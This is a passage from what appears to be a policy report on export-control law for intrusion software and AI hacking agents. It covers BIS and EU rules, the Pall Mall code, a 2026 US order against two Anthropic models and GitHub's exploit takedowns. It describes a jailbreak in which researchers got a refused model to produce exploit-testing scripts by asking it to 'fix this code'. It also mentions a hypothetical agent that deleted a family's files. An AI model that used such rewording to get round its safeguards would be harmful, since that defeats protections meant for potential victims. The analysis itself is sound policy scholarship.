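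BIS received almost 300 comments. According to Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS's later account, many people objected that the entries inaccurately described what the members meant to control and covered more than they had intended. Many also complained that licensing would heavily burden legitimate work and that the control on technology could cripple security research. Members of Congress, academics and civil society groups joined the criticism.

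### The renegotiated text

The wording that people objected to in the BIS draft came from the agreed Wassenaar list, so the United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to change it. Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, joined the American delegation as a technical expert and helped to negotiate exceptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks.

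The group published the result in December 2017. Three things changed:

- The 2013 text covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, which could describe a program that a defender used to study malware. The new text says "command and control".
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and incident response means exchanging the necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.
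- The software control no longer applies to programs that only provide updates, as long as the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised them. An updater also changes how other programs run, so the old text could have included some of them by accident.

The Wassenaar exception for vulnerability disclosure covers technology but not software. Someone may explain an exploit to a foreign software maker without a licence, but the exception doesn't cover sending the controlled tool that launches it. The United States later addressed much of this gap through its own rules.

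BIS published those rules on 21 October 2021, nearly eight years after the original decision, and this time received only 12 comments. The rules took effect in March 2022, and BIS issued a final version that May.

### What needs a licence and what doesn't

The American control list gives each kind of item a code. These are the main codes for intrusion software, leaving out the separate controls on equipment for monitoring national networks:

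| Item | Code | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit or other intrusion software | None of these | No |
| Software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | 4D004 | Yes |
| Systems and equipment for the same purposes | 4A005 | Yes |
| Software for developing or producing either of the above | 4D001.a | Yes |
| Technology for developing, producing or using any of the controlled items above | 4E001.a | Yes, except for disclosure and incident response |
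| Technology for developing intrusion software | 4E001.c | Yes, except for disclosure and incident response |

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that the software entry doesn't cover exploits, even unpublished ones. BIS says it therefore wouldn't ask a company for the details of a zero-day before granting a licence. Some military exploits may still need a licence under the separate rules on weapons.

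Some programs both break into a device and control other intrusion software from there. In one of its answers, BIS treats these programs as intrusion software, which is not controlled. An implant that runs on the victim's machine may therefore need no licence, even though the console its operator uses does.

Bromley and Brockmann report that some other governments read the same words as covering exploits. A government official told them that the controls apply to exploits unless the transfer is part of vulnerability disclosure, and a representative of a company that develops exploits said its exports needed licences. Part of the difference may arise because such companies usually deliver exploits with technical information that the technology entry does cover. But a researcher who sends an exploit without that information from one member state to another can't assume that both governments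 would classify it the same way.

### Published agents

How the export rules apply to an AI hacking agent depends mainly on whether its code is already public. Under *Published*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online collection of its regulations, software is not subject to the export rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The licences on Strix, Shannon's free edition and T3MP3ST let anyone pass the code on, so all three should qualify. Someone who publishes an agent this way doesn't need to ask who is downloading it or from which country.

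However, agents usually encrypt some of their traffic, and published encryption software stays under the rules unless its source code is public too. BIS's *Encryption items* explains that public source code is outside the rules, and that authors need to notify the government only if they use non-standard cryptography. Few agent authors would have reason to invent their own encryption. An author who uses standard cryptography could still have export duties if they post only a ready-to-run program, but would have none if they also post the source code.

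Charging money doesn't by itself remove the exclusion. A subscription that anyone may buy can count as publication if subscribers may pass the software on. Companies that sell hacking tools normally forbid customers to share them, because otherwise the first customer could give the product away. The paid edition of Shannon has features that Keygraph doesn't publish, so the export rules could apply to it even though the free edition is exempt and may do much the same damage.

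This rule restricts authors who share their tools cautiously more than those who publish them openly. Fang and colleagues, who withheld their agent's code, could need a licence to send it privately to a colleague in another country, depending on what it does and who the colleague is. They would not need one to post it publicly on GitHub. Checking each buyer, as Cobalt Strike's seller did, also keeps a product under the rules.

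The exclusion doesn't cover files that a machine can use to make a firearm or its main parts, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Regulators could write a similar exception for hacking agents, but it would be harder to draft. A file for printing a gun part has one obvious use, while thousands of developers use Strix to test their own applications.

### Which entry a private agent belongs to

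If the agent isn't public, its exporter has to classify it. The control covers tools specially designed or modified to launch exploits or malware that meet the definition of intrusion software. BIS says this leaves out some penetration testing software, including scanners that list machines or find weaknesses without exploiting them, and tools that aren't designed to avoid detection.

This is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a conventional toolkit, whose maker knows which exploits it contains and can check them against the definition. An agent's model may write a new exploit during the run. Some of these exploits will get past antivirus software or a sandbox, while others, including many attacks on web applications, will only take advantage of careless programming. The word "generate" in the entry suggests that an agent built to produce evasive exploits is covered, even if it contains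 none when exported. The maker's choices would probably matter a great deal. An instruction telling the model to avoid antivirus software would be strong evidence that the agent belongs under 4D004, and the maker of an agent that doesn't try to evade detection has a good argument that it isn't covered.

The phrase "specially designed" also limits which underlying components the control covers. PentestGPT now runs on general coding assistants, which nobody designed for intrusion, but the instructions and tools it adds to them may count as specially designed. The entry is a poor fit for a general language model, however good the model is at hacking, and the US government used a separate order for Anthropic's models in June 2026.

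An agent that meets the description of 4D004 is often classified under the encryption entries instead, because those take precedence if the product also contains usable encryption of the kind the regulations control. BIS gives password cracking and ordinary 256-bit file encryption as examples of features that put a testing tool under those entries. Many commercial tools had been classified as encryption items for years before the intrusion software rule existed, and the rule didn't change their classification.

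The maker of such a product can usually rely on an older exemption, License Exception ENC. BIS lists "network penetration tools" among the items that need a formal classification request. Once the maker has filed the request, it can start selling to users in a list of mostly allied countries. If the tool can break encryption, government customers in those countries must wait. After 30 days, the maker can also sell to non-government users in most other countries. Sales to government customers outside the listed countries generally need a licence. The maker must report many of its foreign sales twice a year.

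The rules treat source code separately. If the maker exports the exploit-launching code without the encryption code, the intrusion software entries can apply to it again. A company that hires a contractor abroad to improve its agent could therefore need to classify what it sends the contractor differently from what it sends customers.

### License Exception ACE

An agent that stays under 4D004 may still leave the United States without a licence, because the 2021 rule came with an exemption of its own, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, whether it applies depends mainly on the recipient:

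| Recipient | Position under ACE |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under embargo, such as Iran or North Korea | Not covered |
| Government bodies of countries on any of five US lists of concern, which include China and Israel | Not covered, except for some transfers to police and incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private users in countries of national security concern or under a US arms embargo, such as China | Not covered, except for favoured recipients and people fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack |
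| Everyone else | Covered |

The favoured recipients are subsidiaries of American companies, banks and other financial firms, insurers, and civil health institutions. Anyone acting on behalf of a government body also counts as one, as do some businesses, such as telecoms companies and airports, in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. One company complained that it would have to check whether freelance researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement.

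ACE gave researchers much of what the 2015 draft would have denied them. A Chinese engineer at an American security company can see the source code of a controlled tool, as long as the engineer isn't acting for the Chinese government. American researchers can send the tool itself to a private company that needs it to fix a flaw. But BIS says that wanting to improve a customer's security in general does not make an export to China vulnerability disclosure, because the recipient must be responsible for fixing a flaw.

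The difference between the two exemptions is hard to defend. Under ACE, an American company needs a licence to sell a hacking tool without encryption to an ordinary private business in China, unless the sale fits one of the exceptions above. Under ENC, it can sell the same business a version with encryption after the 30-day review, which at least lets BIS examine the product first.

### When the exporter has reason to know

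Exporters cannot use ACE if they know, or have "reason to know", at the time of the transfer that someone will use the item to interfere with information or systems without the owner's authorisation. Several commenters asked BIS to clarify this standard, and one asked whether it differed from ordinary knowledge. BIS replied in Federal Register (2022) that it used the same definition as in the rest of its regulations. That definition includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS declined to write special guidance for the security industry and pointed to its general advice on knowing one's customer.

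At the same time, BIS added this condition to ENC for network penetration tools and some related products. It explained that a seller could otherwise have avoided the condition by adding encryption to the tool.

This test is stricter than the one American criminal law applied to the sugar sellers in *Falcone*, whose knowledge of the distilling was not enough to convict them. An exporter with similar knowledge loses the exemption and has to apply for a licence. A person who wilfully exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum that Taylor Huddleston faced for NanoCore.

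The condition applies to each transfer separately. A company that knows that one in a thousand of its customers is a criminal, but can't tell which, probably doesn't have reason to know that any given sale will lead to a break-in. It would have reason to know if the customer asked for help staying hidden inside a network that clearly belonged to someone else.

The condition does not apply to people who publish their code openly, because the regulations do not cover that code. The people who kept distributing ARTEX after the attacks on South Korean banks knew far more about its misuse than most sellers know about their customers. If an open copy of ARTEX meets the test for published software, that knowledge makes no difference under American export law.

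### Hosted agents

In a case close to a hosted service, a professional tester asked BIS whether running testing software from a server in the United States for clients abroad required a licence. BIS answered that this was not an export, and that the regulations control goods, software and technology, not services. It also said that sending an exploit to a foreign computer needs no licence, because exploits aren't controlled. But if the tester first downloads a controlled tool onto the client's network, that could be an export. Testers who travel with the tool on a laptop can generally use an exemption for the tools of their trade.

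In that example, the professional operated the software. The customer of a hosted AI agent has more control over the tool, because they enter a target on a web page and let the agent work. The software still never leaves the company's server, so the same answer probably applies. Sanctions law does cover services, however, and may forbid the company to accept customers in countries such as Iran.

Elsewhere the answer depends on the country. Bromley and Brockmann found that governments disagree about who the exporter is when software stays on a server, which step requires a licence, and whether using software without downloading it is an export. The Netherlands and Germany have published guidance on software in the cloud, but many states have not, and the EU is still writing common guidelines.

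American export control has little effect on the two most common ways of distributing an AI hacking agent, open publication and hosting. It mainly covers private copies that customers install themselves. Excluding published code is harder to justify on safety grounds than excluding hosted agents, because only a host can cut off abusive users.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 applies directly in every member state. Its control list incorporates the Wassenaar entries, and the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) most recently replaced it in November 2025. Neither list covers software in the public domain, even if it carries copyright conditions, so an agent under an ordinary open-source licence should be exempt in Europe too. The EU has no direct copy of ACE, and national authorities decide on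 export licences.

When the buyer is a foreign army, police force or similar body, member states must consider human rights and refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or other serious abuses. Bromley and Brockmann point out that this assessment may not apply to a sale to a private company, which might develop spyware or run it for a government.

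Article 5 of the regulation is a catch-all rule that can require a licence for unlisted items. It covers products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring or extracting data. An exporter needs a licence if the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authorities can notify an exporter that it needs one, or the exporter can raise the matter itself.

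An AI hacking agent would rarely meet these conditions. Its maker designed it to break into systems, and watching a particular person is only one thing an intruder might do afterwards. A criminal who steals a clinic's records is not engaged in internal repression. Article 5 better fits a company that sells a modified agent to a secret police force, which is close to the case that led to the controls.

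Nobody seems to have used Article 5. Bromley and Brockmann report no case of a member state telling an exporter that it required a licence, or of an exporter asking whether it did. They suggest that its narrow wording may be the reason. Britain has a different catch-all, which it widened in 2022 to cover items intended for the police, security services or armed forces of embargoed countries, or for people working on their behalf. It also added China to the list of countries. An official told Bromley and Brockmann that Britain had used the rule to stop or review exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. The rule depends on who the customer is, so officials don't have to prove that the product was designed for spying.

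EU states may also add national controls for public security or human rights. Germany, for example, controls technical support for exported surveillance tools. Such a rule could affect a company that updates an agent's model and instructions after selling it.

### The Pall Mall code

France and Britain started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 because they thought export controls alone could not manage the market in commercial hacking. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. The code has been endorsed by 27 states, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Ghana, but not by Israel or China.

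States that endorse the code promise to use export controls, where they apply, to limit irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. They should weigh the risk of repression when they decide on a licence, and approve sales only to a specific user for a lawful and legitimate purpose. They should also explore how to be more open about their decisions, and encourage sellers to investigate how their products might affect human rights.

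The officials behind the process have concentrated on spyware, hacking for hire, and the trade in software flaws and exploits. A hosted AI agent that attacks targets on request looks much like hacking for hire, which the Wassenaar lists mostly miss because no controlled item has to cross a border. The code at least identifies the problem. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that export law may be the wrong tool for services and that governments could regulate them in other ways, such as the licensing systems that Switzerland and several other states apply to private security firms.

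The code also fits free agents poorly. The working definitions used at a February 2024 meeting of the process led by France and Britain refer to tools and services from companies. Volunteers who write open-source software have no licence applications for governments to judge and no customers to investigate. Governments can still act against a free tool, but the code does not commit them to doing so.

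### Licences and enforcement

There are few figures on how the control works. For the United States, the clearest come from a forecast BIS made when it wrote the rule. It expected 170 extra licence applications a year from the whole package, including network surveillance equipment, with only 50 of these coming from the new intrusion software entries. It expected that another 1,010 shipments a year under those entries could use ACE, and put the total paperwork cost at $2,520 a year.

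One company said BIS's estimate was far too low because the rules were so complicated to follow. BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better number. Both points are fair. The estimate covers the 29.6 minutes needed to fill in a form, but not the time lawyers and engineers spend working out whether a form is necessary. The figure of 50 assumes that 0.03% of relevant shipments would need a licence, and BIS did not show how it arrived at that share. If the forecast is roughly right, the control affects very few sales. A low number of applications could also mean that small companies don't know they need to apply.

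The EU has published some licence data on cyber-surveillance items since January 2025, covering 2022 and 2023, but only 14 member states contributed. The tables give the number of applications, refusals and destinations for each kind of item, but they don't match any licence to both a country and a product. Britain publishes enough detail to identify the licences it has granted, and Switzerland also lists those it has refused.

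Enforcement is even harder to assess. Bromley and Brockmann urge states to publish the results of completed cases so that exporters can see what happens to offenders. They also describe authorities that lack the technical staff to judge whether a product meets the definition, and sellers that stay away from export conferences to avoid attention. A government that refuses a licence may have to defend the decision in court, and hacking software is harder to link to a particular abuse than a weapon is.

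Britain's 2015 notice remains the only national document devoted to the scope of the intrusion software entries. Companies still don't know how the entries apply when someone writes an exploit to test a client's defences and no disclosure follows. This is an ordinary part of penetration testing, and an AI agent may do it many times in one run.

Updating the text for AI would be slow. Every member has to agree to a change, so Russia could block one. States may adopt stricter national rules without waiting, but an exporter could then move to a country without them.

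### Where the volunteer and the company stand

In the invented case, the volunteer needs no export licence. The agent's source code is on GitHub under terms that let anyone copy it, which puts it outside the American rules and, under the public-domain exclusion, outside the European ones. This is true even if the criminal who attacked the dental clinic downloaded it in another country.

The volunteer could still break the rules by sharing the tool privately, for example by emailing an unpublished version that is better at avoiding antivirus software to a stranger abroad who asks for it. That version isn't public, and its purpose brings it close to the wording of 4D004. If the stranger had mentioned wanting to get into a clinic, the volunteer could not use ACE, because there would be good reason to expect an unauthorised break-in. Posting the same version publicly would have avoided the licence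 requirement, although the conversation could still matter in a criminal case.

The company that sells the hosted version probably exports nothing under American rules, because the agent stays on the company's server. The accident with the family's photographs doesn't change this, because the agent deleted files and no controlled software went to the family or the accountants.

If the company also sold a private copy for customers to install, it would have to classify that copy. If the copy included encryption, the company could export it to an accountancy office in Shanghai under ENC after the review. If it didn't, the company would need a licence unless the sale fit one of ACE's exceptions. The company could send either version to a private dental clinic in Shanghai without a licence, because medical institutions get favourable treatment under ACE, as long as the company had no reason to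 think the clinic would use the software on anybody else's systems.

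## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, had advised security testers that running software on an American server for clients abroad is not an export. On 12 June 2026 the department took a different view of two language models on Anthropic's servers. It ordered the company to get a licence before any foreigner used them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Its reasoning could also apply to companies that sell hosted hacking agents, which the Wassenaar control on intrusion software mostly does not cover.

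### From the bypass to the truce

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had been giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders since April.

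Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way past its filters. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models.

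At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received no specific details of the security concern and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

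The two sides describe that Friday differently. A senior White House official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning before that day. Both accounts could be true. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

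The order covered Mythos 5 even though its users didn't need a bypass, and an earlier dispute may explain why. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the telecoms company when asked, but the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

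On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

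Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious bypasses. Mythos 5 initially went back only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for others, so officials kept a say in who could use the model after the order ended.

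### Which power the government used

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national.

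The letter relied on two powers other than the intrusion software control. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

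The main legal question is whether using a model remotely is an export. Even the rule on foreigners inside the United States applies only if the exporter "releases" controlled technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software without a transfer of technology or source code is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

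The government could reply that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, a general point Loveless (2026) makes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. It could also argue that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, so that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review finds this second argument weak, because people can also recover source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet BIS doesn't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

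A better argument, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some of the models' answers could count as controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. The control list already includes technology for developing intrusion software, so this isn't far-fetched. However, it supports a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters can't block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

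### No threshold and little chance to appeal

The Commerce Department published no technical threshold, so another developer couldn't know whether its model was strong enough to receive the same letter. The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. It disclaimed any power to create licensing requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the tests for deciding which models fall under the scheme are classified.

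The Biden administration had taken a more open approach by publishing a limit. Its January 2025 rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Training computation is a weak indicator of hacking ability, but a company could check in advance whether its model exceeded the limit. The Trump administration abandoned the rule. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could still publish a threshold for models like Mythos in a holding category of its control list.

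*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who report software flaws, complained that there was "no visible appeal". Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual website, but the order stayed in force until BIS replaced it with another letter. Suing was a poor alternative because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

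In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including Sam Liccardo and Jay Obernolte, asked for the missing reasons, including what evidence the department had, whether it had judged freely downloadable models by the same standard, and what would end the order. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary scheme.

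### The government's case

Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. It then released one with filters, which a trusted company bypassed within days. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official likewise blamed the company's response. A government can't take back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service has already obtained, so waiting for proof of harm would have meant acting too late.

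The best reply is that the bypass gave only help that was already available from other models. Amazon's researchers had used it to find a number of flaws and, in one case, to get code that demonstrated an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models found the same flaws. Every model it tried produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Chinese military intelligence could therefore already get this particular help from a Chinese model.

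Anthropic ran those tests and had much to gain from the result. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, not the exploit code. However, outsiders reached much the same conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to the technical staff involved, said Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

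Officials could still reasonably argue that a small bypass suggests a larger one will follow, but that argument applies to every strong model, because nobody knows how to make one that users can't trick. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a security decision or a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute.

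### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked the models to look for security issues in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

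Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. A flaw has to be found before it can be repaired. To check the repair, a tester needs something that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, and such a test is close to being an exploit.

The open letter to Lutnick that Stamos organised and Moussouris backed made a similar case. Its signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that secure code review shouldn't count as an offensive ability. They also said that Chinese open models were only months behind. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former security chiefs. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues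 had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures add little to what is known about the bypass, though they are good evidence that defenders value the models.

Some in the profession also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman of the security startup Embroidery said the letter's claims contradicted each other, and that most defenders would not have access to Mythos even if the government gave in.

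The best answer to Moussouris is that a break-in requires much more than finding or fixing a flaw, even though those two are hard to separate. An attacker has to make the exploit work against a live system, often chain it with others, and get something out of it. Anthropic's filters rely on this difference, treating requests to build exploit chains as clearly harmful and requests to find flaws as ambiguous. For Fable 5 they block both, along with many requests that are probably innocent. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's bypass could not "meaningfully be fixed", but Anthropic blocked it in about two weeks. She was right about the drawback, since Anthropic admits that the new filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

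A filter relies mainly on the request, and a dental clinic's consultant may type the same words as someone attacking the clinic. To tell them apart, a company has to know who is asking and who owns the target system.

### How the laboratories decide who gets in

Anthropic uses both methods. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when a filter blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses, and paid outside researchers or staff to look for them before criminals did. After consulting the government, it chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 and relaxed some of the filters for them.

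OpenAI went through a similar process under pressure. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want government vetting of users to become permanent.

These checks worked better for large organisations than for individuals, because Anthropic could vet a bank for Glasswing but could not tell which of its ordinary users were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would help with export compliance but do little for safety, since many criminals are US citizens. Approval by organisation gives independent researchers who want the unfiltered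 model no way to prove good faith.

### Is gating now reasonable care?

Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no reliable radios to receive the forecast, even though most of the industry hadn't adopted such radios.

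Gating seems to be becoming normal for the strongest closed models. Two leading laboratories have done it, the executive order encourages early release to "trusted partners", and Anthropic is drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But the practice is only months old, and OpenAI adopted it in June because the government asked. Even so, a lawyer suing a laboratory that had released a Mythos-class model with no filters or checks would already have a strong comparison to make. The lawyer would have no such comparison in a suit over a free agent, because dozens of people publish these agents and almost none of them check who uses them.

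A rule requiring every publisher to check its users would in practice ban open publication. Courts usually weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger it prevents, and the volunteer in the invented case would have to abandon the project to comply. That may be justified for an exceptionally dangerous tool, but not for every scanner. So when an author can't check users, the useful question is whether a tool with those features should be public at all.

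Anthropic's scale could help to answer it. The company designed the scale for bypasses and nobody has adopted it for tools, but its four criteria carry over fairly well:

| Criterion | Amazon's bypass | The volunteer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes the user beyond existing tools | Very little, since weaker models did the same | Little if similar agents are free, a long way if they aren't |
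| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Few | Many |
| How little work an attack then takes | Several manual steps | Stating a goal |
| How easy it is to obtain | Hard, until the press printed the three words | One download |

The agent does worse than the model on most rows of the table, although the government shut down the model. The first row is also the easiest for authors to abuse, because they can point to one another's tools.

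The volunteer can't copy Fable's safeguards either. Nachez (2026) explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies them while the model is running, separately from the weights, so a downloaded copy would not include them. The volunteer could set the agent to use a filtered model by default at no cost. This would stop some careless users, but a criminal can change the setting.

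### Published agents and downloadable models

The section of the regulations that Lutnick cited applies only to items subject to the export rules, and published software isn't. A similar letter therefore couldn't restrict Strix, the free edition of Shannon or the remaining public copies of ARTEX. The same should be true of models whose weights anyone may download and pass on, which even the Biden rule didn't restrict.

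Unpublished weights on a company's own servers are still subject to the export rules, and Rozenshtein considers them the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. BIS could try to stop an American developer from posting weights by sending it a letter beforehand, since posting them would make them available to every foreigner at once. Such an order would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and it would give BIS little power over Moonshot or DeepSeek.

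The June order may have made downloadable models more popular. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to consider open models. Customers who move to open models for that reason get models that no developer can filter or switch off.

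The theory that access is an export matters most to the hosted company in the invented case. Mayer Brown warns that cloud tools that find software flaws could face the same treatment if BIS extends its reasoning, although BIS may have meant to address only the unusual abilities of these two models. BIS published a rule on remote access in November, but its licence requirement applies to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

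If BIS sent the hosted company a letter like Anthropic's, the company would need a licence before an accountancy office in Shanghai, or a Canadian on a work visa at an office in Ohio, could use its tool to test their own network. Either could download the volunteer's version without a licence.

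## GitHub's rules on exploit code and two disputed removals

GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, hosts most free hacking agents. It can take code down in minutes without a court order or a licence, whereas an export order can't recall code that is already public. Security researchers widely protested two of GitHub's removals, and both times the code attacked Microsoft products.

### The Exchange code of March 2021

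On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers could combine the flaws to take control of a server over the internet, and researchers named the main one ProxyLogon. A group that Microsoft linked to China had been using the flaws since January. After the release, other groups rushed to attack servers whose owners hadn't installed the fixes.

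On 10 March Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, posted exploit code on GitHub. The code had a few bugs, but Marcus Hutchins, a former malware author, got it working on a test machine after some fixes. GitHub removed it within hours. The company said that such code has educational value, but that it had to balance this against the safety of others, and that attackers were actively using the flaw it targeted.

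Dave Kennedy, who founded the security company TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had deleted a researcher's code for attacking a Microsoft product even though a patch was already out. Hutchins replied that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched and that releasing a nearly complete attack was reckless. The following month, Project Zero adopted a policy of allowing 30 days for installing a fix, and by that standard Jang published about three weeks early. Tenable also complained about the removal, saying that defenders lose access to such code while criminals keep it.

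GitHub also had trouble pointing to a rule that Jang had broken by posting source code. Its guidelines at the time banned people from using the site to deliver exploits to victims, but expressly allowed them to post source code that others could turn into exploits.

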